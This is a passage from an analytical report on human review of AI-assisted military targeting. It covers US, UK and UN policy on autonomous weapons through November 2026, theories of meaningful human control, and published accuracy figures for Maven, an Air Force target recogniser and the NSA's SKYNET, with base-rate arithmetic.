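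The directive is also poorly suited to a reviewer's mistake. Its purpose is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. When a reviewer approves a wrong label on a truck full of drill pipe, everyone involved intends to hit that truck, but only because they don't know what it is carrying. The directive's definition of failure does include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. But its safeguards are written mainly for a weapon that does something its operator did not want, and they help less when the operator chooses the wrong target because of what the screen shows.

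### The Political Declaration and British policy

In November 2023, the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it a year later. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under one clause, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits, make judgments suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

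The declaration describes the reviewer's problem more directly than most official texts, but it is not legally binding, and the clause relies on training alone. An analyst who understands automation bias may still have only three minutes and no second source to check the label against.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can either supervise the system live or set its limits beforehand. The second option makes the British standard almost as flexible as the American one, although some readers take the British standard as a promise that a person will approve every strike. It is also disputed whether either standard amounts to meaningful human control, which many governments have argued over at the United Nations. JSP 936, the ministry's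 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies across British defence, so it also covers software that only advises.

### A rewrite of the directive and the response in Congress

Congress has so far mostly used the annual defence authorisation acts to require the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Congressional Research Service lists three such requirements. Under the fiscal 2024 act, the defence secretary must tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain it. The fiscal 2025 act requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive. That section does very little for a person reviewing labels in Maven, because the software doesn't need senior review and so doesn't need a waiver.

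The Pentagon did not reissue the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes the memorandum's instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI.

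A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to DefenseScoop, he also asked how the new version would guard against harm from the recommendations of decision-support systems, which the current text mostly leaves out. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised directive is publicly known, so the January 2023 version remains the latest available.

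Senator Elissa Slotkin had introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. Her office's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), said the bill would ban firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". The bill's text is looser and would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It uses the directive's flexible wording and does not require anyone to authorise each attack.

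Unlike the directive, the bill sets a measurable standard. The defense secretary could waive the prohibition for up to a year at a time, but would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required it. The secretary would also have to certify that the weapon's probability of producing a result contrary to the commander's intent was no higher than the "documented error rate of trained human operators" doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions.

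To use this clause, the Pentagon would have to measure how often people get targets wrong, which would be valuable in itself. But a weapon could pass the comparison because human review is poor. Suppose analysts wrongly approve 2 targets in 100 when they have an hour per file, and 9 in 100 when they have one minute. A weapon that gets 6 in 100 wrong would pass only when compared with the hurried analysts, so a force that rushes its reviewers would make it easier to justify replacing them. The clause also covers only autonomous weapons, so it sets no limit on errors when a person approves the software's suggestion.

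Slotkin expected her bill to go into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, she told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the act in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's rules on autonomy largely follow a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and include substantial parts of a third, by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which also appears in Slotkin's bill, but the article does not list her error-rate test among the provisions the committee adopted.

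The Senate draft would write the directive's review process into law and specify more of what judgment requires. Systems would have to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records could help investigators find out whether a reviewer had seen the drill pipe. But the draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

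Kelly's amendment would codify the directive, which permits weapons that select and engage targets on their own once someone has activated them. Small Wars Journal therefore overstated the amendment's effect when it reported that it would stop the Pentagon from eliminating human involvement in the kill chain. The House committee's version is less substantial and, according to the Arms Control Association, defers more to the Pentagon. As of mid-November 2026, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

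### Whether existing doctrine is enough

The armed forces can make a serious case that they need no special rules for people who review machine output. Their legal duties are the same whether a tip comes from a classifier or from a soldier with binoculars. Several people with different expertise handle each deliberate target, and a named commander answers for the result. When the Pentagon revised the directive, Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, stressed that those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must still act with appropriate care and under the law of war. A compulsory five-minute review could get people killed when a launcher is about to fire, and would add nothing when analysts have already watched a target for a week. The American government has also argued that automated identification can reduce civilian casualties, in which case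 slowing it down could also harm civilians.

Critics can reply that doctrine requires checks without specifying what a check involves. The protocol, the joint doctrine and the directive set no minimum review time and no maximum rate of wrong approvals. A staff could spend twenty seconds or an hour on each file and in either case report that it had vetted, validated and approved every target. American standards list information that a target file must contain, such as the target's location and function, but the public texts do not require the person checking a label to see evidence from outside the model that produced it. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it gives no figures, and these thresholds concern the machine's performance.

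The military's objection to a fixed minimum review time is convincing, because an analyst can stare at a blurred image for five minutes and learn nothing. The objection is much weaker when applied to measuring reviewers' errors, which need not delay any real strike. A force could put trucks loaded with drill pipe into its exercises, label them as launchers and count how many its reviewers approve as targets. It could repeat the exercise with less time per file, or without the radar data, and see how much the number rises. Commanders would then know roughly how reliable their own staff's approvals are.

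## What counts as meaningful human control

Counting wrong approvals would show commanders how often their reviewers fail, but not how good a review must be for a person to count as having controlled the attack. Lawyers, philosophers and campaigners have argued about this since 2013, mostly under the name "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that people must control the use of force in substance as well as form.

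### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 is a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons and is named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. In April 2013 it published a paper on British policy. The government had promised that people would always control its weapons, and Article 36 objected that the promise left out what those people would do. It asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

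Later that year the organisation listed what meaningful human control would require. The people responsible for an attack need to know about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why the system suggested this object as a target. Someone must take a positive step to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes added that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not have control in a substantive sense. Campaigners used the phrase "meaningful human control" mainly against weapons that need no human approval, but from early on it was also used to criticise bad human review.

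The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly among diplomats, who began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. They could not agree on what autonomy is, and the phrase let them discuss the human role without settling that first. The word "meaningful" was also vague enough that a government that wanted a ban and one that wanted to keep its automatic missile defences could both support the phrase.

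### Informed operators, responsive systems and shared control

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, wanted a version that armed forces could apply to weapons they already had. Their *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) contains three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
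3. Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

Under the condition on testing and training, people exercise part of the control in the years before a war. An officer who launches a well-tested missile at a ship beyond the horizon can meet all three conditions without seeing the ship.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven start from a theory of free will in which people control an action when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They apply this idea to a whole system, including its machines, operators and procedures. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Their tracing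 condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and its possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold them answerable for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, and a weapon that nobody steers could in principle meet both. A system could also fail both even if a person had to press a button at every step.

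In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how air forces plan attacks, concludes that control is spread across a military organisation and has to be judged by looking at the whole targeting process. She thought the debate was wrong to focus on the person who releases the weapon. Her example is a fighter pilot who drops guided bombs on a planned target. Other people have chosen the target, fixed its coordinates, matched it with a weapon and estimated the civilian harm, and clouds may hide it completely. If control means that the person who releases the weapon examines and chooses the target, this pilot has almost none, although nobody would call the bomb autonomous.

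### An analyst with ten seconds

An analyst might see a label, "rocket launcher", with a score of 0.87 and a position on a map. The analyst has full authority to refuse and would not be punished for doing so. But the next item arrives in ten seconds, and the analyst cannot open the drone video or any of the data behind the label.

This review fails Horowitz and Scharre's conditions. The decision may be conscious, but it is hardly informed, and nothing on the screen would help the analyst find out whether the truck is carrying drill pipe. A defender of the arrangement could reply that such labels were right 98 times in 100 in tests in the same region, and that the analyst had learned this in training. That would count as information about the target and might be enough for a lone vehicle in a desert, but it would not show who else was in the street.

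Applying the tracking condition means checking whether a different load would change the outcome. If the same truck were carrying rockets and had the same score, the analyst would see an identical screen and have no reason to decide differently, so the system does not respond to the load, which is the fact that matters most.

A little arithmetic shows why authority to refuse does not help here. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.75 produced 60 flags, of which 31 were launchers and 29 were other vehicles. Let a be the share of the launchers that the analyst approves, and b the share of the other vehicles. The share of approved targets that really are launchers is then:

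31a / (31a + 29b)

An analyst who cannot tell launchers from harmless vehicles approves both at the same rate, so the share of launchers among the approved targets remains 31 in 60, or 52 per cent, however many flags the analyst refuses. Refusing half of them at random would spare 14 or 15 harmless vehicles and about as many launchers. If the analyst can watch the video, and so approves 95 per cent of the launchers and only 20 per cent of the other vehicles, the share rises to 84 per cent. These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, a reviewer can make a target list more accurate only by telling right labels from wrong ones.

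A better classifier could also meet the tracking condition by giving drill pipe a low score, and the analyst would then add little. People who want a human decision before every attack will find this unsatisfying, but it follows from treating control as a property of the whole system.

It is less clear whether the system meets the tracing condition. The analyst knows that others will hold them answerable but does not know how often the model is wrong. The engineer who chose the threshold knows the error rates but may never have thought of themselves as answerable for a strike. The best candidate is the officer who decided that ten seconds was enough, provided that this officer could have looked at the test results. If so, the person to question after a mistake is someone who never saw the truck, and the system meets the tracing condition but fails the tracking one.

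On Ekelhof's view, the analyst resembles the pilot above the clouds, whose ignorance of the target is tolerable because other people have studied it, perhaps for weeks. If specialists watch the truck's video at the vetting stage, the analyst's ten-second review is only a first sort and may do little harm. But if everyone later in the process relies on the label, a dozen people share control over the timing, the weapon and the legal advice, while nobody controls the identification. Ekelhof's account helps show where to look for human control, but it doesn't set a standard for how much is enough, so a force could claim to have control simply because many officers were involved.

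On all three accounts, it therefore matters whether somebody who could stop the attack had evidence about the truck that did not come from the model. As a remedy, Horowitz and Scharre's conditions suggest giving the operator more information, while under Ekelhof's approach, a proper check by someone else would be enough.

Someone also chose to allow only ten seconds for review. The law of war requires only "feasible" precautions, and a hurried staff may say that no more was feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues persuasively that a force that adopts a method which shortens the time for checking cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. It also separates several reasons why a reviewer may be unable to question an output: nobody can explain the model's reasoning, the data is classified, or the documentation is missing. Engineers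 cannot easily solve the first problem, but a commander can often solve the other two by changing a permission or insisting on a record. The analyst in this case mainly needs a button that opens the video.

### Who answers for the mistake

Many people want meaningful human control because they fear that without it nobody will be responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the argument in 2004. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. If a machine learns from data, neither may be able to predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

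Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers may have warned of the risk, the commander could not predict the particular attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly take responsibility for each death, so armies should not use such weapons.

The usual reply is that commanders do not have to foresee a particular mistake to be answerable for it. An officer who sends out a weapon known to misidentify one target in twenty has chosen to run that risk. The state also remains responsible for what its forces do. This argument is persuasive for moral blame and state responsibility, but less so for criminal guilt, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge.

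Decision support can put responsibility on someone who had little control, even though it seems to close the gap by having a named person approve every target. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" (2019). The nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the institution and its technology, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. For example, the log contains the night-shift analyst's name but not the name of whoever withheld the video.

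Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, focuses on commanders instead. She concludes that they need to understand these systems better and that armed forces must allow enough time to verify algorithm-generated targets. This gives responsibility to people who can change the procedure, which seems right.

### Objections to the standard

The most common complaint about "meaningful human control" is that the phrase is too vague to apply. American diplomats argued in 2018 that a focus on control would obscure the real problems, and they preferred the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", though "appropriate" is at least as vague. Defenders reply that the law of war already depends on vague words, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm. This reply is only partly convincing, because military manuals, court judgments and decades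 of argument have given those words some content, while there is very little practice to define "meaningful". The better reply is that people can make the standard specific, as Horowitz and Scharre did, and the ten-second review fails their conditions.

Another objection is that the standard requires more of machines than people have ever achieved. In the Second World War, bomber crews dropped bombs on cities at night with little idea where they would land. Ekelhof's pilot cannot see the target either. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warn against a definition that ordinary weapons would not meet. If software identifies launchers better than tired analysts, requiring human judgment could kill more civilians.

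This objection is strong against any rule that someone must personally see every target, but much weaker against a rule that someone must have reliable information about each target, because good commanders have always wanted that. Poor practice was not acceptable just because it happened in earlier wars. Software errors can also spread further than one analyst's errors, because the same model may mislabel every pipe lorry in a country on the same afternoon. Whether software or people make fewer mistakes has to be tested, and the answer will differ between a tank in open desert and a man in a crowded street.

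*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, examines air-defence systems, which have had automated functions for decades. As engineers automated more of the work, operators were left to supervise fast, complicated machines, often with seconds to intervene and a poor understanding of how the machine had classified an aircraft. Governments came to regard this as normal. Bode and Watts argue that this practice has quietly set a low standard for acceptable control. If so, a treaty that merely endorsed what armed forces already do would endorse control that has little substance.

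Armed forces can reply that air defence is a special case because incoming missiles leave no time for discussion and the machine usually fires at objects with nobody on board. That argument is fair for a ship's last-ditch gun, but not for the larger systems, which have shot down crewed aircraft by mistake. Nor does a widespread practice automatically become a legal norm, since governments can decide that they have tolerated too much. Bode and Watts want governments to do so, and they propose three requirements, none of which the night-shift analyst would meet: operators should understand how the system works and its weaknesses, know the situation around it, and be able to scrutinise its choice of target before force is used.

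### The Red Cross on advice and on weapons

The ICRC treats decision support and autonomous weapons differently. In its 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict*, it accepts that software can help commanders, for example by combining information about where civilians are, but it says software may only inform people's legal judgments, not replace them. It also worries about people relying too heavily on outputs they cannot examine, and about the speed of decisions. On this view, the night-shift analyst's approval is no substitute for a legal judgment, because the analyst lacks the information needed to make one.

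The ICRC wants a treaty with firm prohibitions on autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on those designed or used to target people. Because soldiers may be wounded or surrendering, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The paper would also limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Unlike these, a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may no longer be a military target by the afternoon.

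Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature deals with objects whose status changes, but not with misidentification. If a model labels a pipe lorry as a launcher, the system classes the lorry as military by nature.

The working paper covers only autonomous weapons. Its proposals would ban a munition that attacked anyone whose personal data scored above seven out of ten. An analyst who saw the same score on a screen would be subject only to existing law, even if they approved the target within seconds, as Israeli officers have described doing in Gaza.

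### Why the United Nations talks are about weapons

Governments negotiate these matters mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It works through separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Software that advises an analyst fits this structure badly. The timing also mattered, because the parties agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2013, four years before Project Maven began. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) then took over, and in 2023 the parties told it to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument.

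The definition of autonomous weapons has mostly excluded decision-support systems, which only suggest targets. The July 2024 draft defined these weapons in almost the same words as the Pentagon's directive, and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed this. Article 36 had asked in 2013 why a system suggested a particular target, but it now supported a definition that left out most decision-support systems, perhaps because it wanted agreement on something.

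In its final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, the group describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On an ordinary reading, the night-shift analyst's click is an intervention, so the arrangement falls outside the definition.

Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, while the final wording requires only that they operate together. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the software that identifies a candidate target might then count as part of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to review its legality. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the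 Netherlands, told delegates that the change made no real difference. But he also said, according to a United Nations transcript, that what matters is a system's capability, not the purpose it was designed for. If a force can switch off the approval step in a settings menu, its system arguably already has the capability to operate without it, even if analysts still approve targets.

Governments have a separate, much less formal forum for software that advises on targeting. They held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 under a General Assembly resolution. Human Rights Watch used the exchanges to call for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. The moratorium would last until states took steps that include ensuring meaningful human control at a speed and scale people can cope with. It would cover the ten-second review, but no group of states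 is negotiating such a rule.

### What the draft text contains on control and automation bias

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not mention "meaningful human control". It describes this judgement and control as needed to ensure that the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons are lawful. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgement and control" meant in September 2025.

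The draft is more useful where it lists measures. States should ensure that:

- a person assesses the legal obligations, particularly for the way the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets;
- the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention;
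- someone can deactivate it in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.

These measures limit what an autonomous weapon can do after launch. Like Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, they rely on preparation. They do not require a person to confirm each target. Another part of the draft, more relevant to the reviewer's problem, says that states should provide understandable interfaces, train operators in the weapon's limits, and take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

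The clause on automation bias does not suit the draft's scope. Such bias is likely to do the most damage where a person approves one target after another, as in decision support, which the draft does not cover. With an autonomous weapon, the clause can help only the commander who decides whether to launch it and the operator who watches it afterwards. The clause also does not specify which measures would satisfy it, although experiments have found that some remedies work better than others.

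A United Nations transcript shows that the group was still discussing the clause in its last session, where one delegation supported it. In den Bosch presented the final text a week after its adoption and described a broad range of measures to reduce risk, but did not mention automation bias by name. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

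The language on control changed as well, to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended putting "human" before both words, since otherwise "control" could mean control by a machine. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. This small difference in wording matters because governments that want little regulation have said explicitly how they read the resulting text.

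### Which states want what

Turkey, which opposes a binding instrument, put its interpretation on record before the group adopted the report. It said the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control at every stage of a weapon's use. It also wanted to keep autonomous functions for self-protection, which is similar to the air-defence practice that worried Bode and Watts.

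Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but it wants each state to choose the form and method. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. Under this position, each government would decide what control is sufficient, so the night-shift analyst could meet the standard. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

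Austria holds that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Together with Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, it proposed starting negotiations on a protocol at once, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported. Some participants wanted to go further, including one delegation that argued for prohibiting any system that does not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

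China and Britain were less definite in September 2026. China supported developing rules within the convention and supported a next mandate that everyone could accept. Britain praised the group's report and wanted to preserve the consensus behind it, but did not commit to a treaty.

Counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 governments that accepted the group's text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. Reuters reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. This support could not decide the matter in Geneva, because the convention works by consensus and a single party can block a proposal.

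### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva in the third week of November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's work. Human Rights Watch had argued in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September text, although weaker than the discussions behind it, was a sufficient basis for a treaty. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

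The parties agreed to have a group of governmental experts develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" and insisting that a binding instrument remains possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

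Both reactions are reasonable. After more than ten years of discussion, the parties have agreed for the first time to draft something. But the states that opposed binding rules kept the power to block them in 2028. The mandate also concerns autonomous weapons, so it does little directly for an analyst who approves suggested targets.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that governments should be ready to start a separate process outside the convention. Supporters of a landmine ban did this and had a treaty by 1997. Its rules were much stricter than the convention could produce, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

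## Accuracy tests and exercises

Armed forces have published very little about how often targeting software is wrong, or how often the person checking it notices. The best-known figures come from officers' remarks, press reports and one set of leaked slides.

### What Maven's percentages measure

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, puts the accuracy of Maven's software at about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later got some use out of it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

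Both figures could be right, because "accuracy" can mean two things. Suppose a frame of video contains ten vehicles, and the software marks eight of them but also marks nine boulders as vehicles. Its recall, the share of vehicles it found, is 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of its marks that are correct, is 8 out of 17, or 47 per cent. Low precision gives the reviewer more false positives to reject, while low recall means the software misses more vehicles.

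*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and its success rate fell in other surroundings. Snow was one known problem in Ukraine in 2022, though Bateman and Manson give no figure for its effect when they discuss the targeting cell there. Both percentages look like recall, but they were reported without counts of false alarms or images. It is also unclear whether "identified" meant noticing a vehicle or telling a tank from a tractor.

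An older set of figures is the most useful because it includes a result for people and software working together. In October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting for the 18th Airborne Corps, described a recent test in which the software alone scored 44 per cent and people alone scored about 85 per cent. When the software showed people where to look, they scored above 95 per cent, and the work took about one hour instead of more than five. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his remarks.

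How favourable this result is to human review depends on whether the percentages measure the share of targets found or precision, the share of marks that were correct. O'Callaghan described an analyst who no longer searched 700 square kilometres of imagery but checked what the computer presented. If the software had found only 44 per cent of the targets, an analyst who looked only at its marks could not have raised that figure. So either the marks drew analysts' attention to other objects nearby, or the figures measure precision, which is the word the magazine uses.

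If the figures measure precision, 44 of every 100 marks were right and 56 were wrong. An analyst who kept all 44 correct marks could let through at most two of the wrong ones and still exceed 95 per cent. That would be excellent reviewing, and it is the strongest public evidence that Maven's human check can work. It would not show how many targets the software and the analyst both missed.

O'Callaghan was describing his own programme, and he did not say how many images or analysts the test used. The analysts had about an hour, which military staff may not have in wartime. His figure of 85 per cent for human analysts is close to Bloomberg's 84, so the two tests may have been similar. If they were, the software improved from 44 to about 60 per cent in under three years, but nobody has published enough to confirm this. Newer models may do much better. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System's performance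 has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises, but it gives no accuracy figure.

### The Air Force recogniser that was confidently wrong

A reviewer can work with a mediocre model if its confidence scores show which labels to doubt. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recogniser whose scores made wrong labels look reliable. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

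The program did well on its first task, finding one surface-to-surface missile in angled views from one sensor. Testers then had it search for several missiles from almost directly above, using a second sensor. Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it rated its confidence at 90 per cent. He blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which change lowered the accuracy. Air Force Times later said the result came from "real conditions", but Defense One's report describes a test.

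An analyst who sees 100 labels with a score of 0.90 will expect about ten to be wrong, but in Simpson's test about 75 would have been. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would not have removed these errors, and an analyst short of time would probably have checked labels with lower scores instead. An on-screen note that the model had not been trained on overhead images could have helped.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls such models "brittle", meaning they fail outside a narrow set of conditions. Carmakers can fix this by filming more streets, but armed forces cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle. Some developers therefore train on artificial images. Newer recognisers may be less brittle than the one Simpson described. But in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira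 and Probasco (2026) still warn that classifiers can report wrong classifications with high confidence.

### SKYNET's test on seven couriers

SKYNET was a program run by the US signals-intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), to search phone records for couriers serving al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Its designers described it in slides dated June 2012, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015).

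The designers had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities belonging to known couriers. They hid one pair, trained a model on the other six and checked whether it could pick out the hidden pair from among 100,000 randomly chosen phones in Pakistan. They repeated this for each pair. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to couriers. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used patterns of calls and travel.

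At a setting that missed half of the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones. The designers then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data, and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

Both rates depend on only a few cases. Missing half of seven pairs means missing three or four, and 0.008 per cent of 100,000 is eight phones, so a few different results would have changed either rate a great deal. Couriers who serve the same leaders may also behave alike, which makes the test weak evidence of how well the model would find anyone else. The data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the model, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

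The designers also ran the model on about 55 million phones. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 with the highest scores, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The ranking was therefore much better than chance at finding people who already interested the agency, though some of them may not have been couriers.

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. A reporter who meets members of armed groups may well travel like a courier. The slide also lists Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he has denied. If his denial is true, a reviewer who checked the score against the agency's own file would have found false information that appeared to support the mistaken score.

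The slides do not fully support Privacy International's title, because they describe a search for phones worth monitoring and do not connect any score to a strike. They are also old, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that the NSA may since have refined or abandoned the method.

### Why 0.18 per cent can mean that almost every flag is wrong

Whether a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent is good depends on the base rate, the share of cases examined that are what the system is looking for. The slides contain no estimate of the number of couriers, so suppose 2,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, or one in 27,500.

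1. The model misses half of the couriers, so it flags 1,000 of them.
2. The other 54,998,000 phones do not belong to couriers.
3. The model wrongly flags 0.18 per cent of those, which is about 99,000.
4. It therefore flags about 100,000 phones in all.
5. Of these, 99,000 are wrong, or 99 per cent.

In general, if p is the base rate, h the share of real targets that the model flags and f its false alarm rate, then:

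share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + hp)

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of couriers:

| Couriers among 55 million phones | Wrong flags at a 0.18% false alarm rate | Wrong flags at a 0.008% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| 2,000 | 99.0% | 81.5% |
| 20,000 | 90.8% | 30.5% |

Overall accuracy hides the problem. With 2,000 couriers and the higher false alarm rate, the model classifies 99.8 per cent of all phones correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would classify 99.996 per cent correctly.

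In the earlier example of trucks and launchers, a threshold of 0.75 wrongly flagged 29 of 960 harmless vehicles, or 3 per cent. That is nearly 17 times the higher of SKYNET's false-positive rates. Yet only about half of the flags were wrong, because one vehicle in 25 was a launcher. Searching a whole population for a rare kind of person is much harder than searching a battlefield for vehicles.

Human review can be slow and still leave many errors. If analysts spent half an hour on each of the 100,000 flagged phones, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 people for a year. Even if they were very good, approving 95 per cent of the couriers and only 5 per cent of everyone else, they would approve 950 couriers and about 4,950 other people. About 84 per cent of the people on the approved list would still not be couriers.

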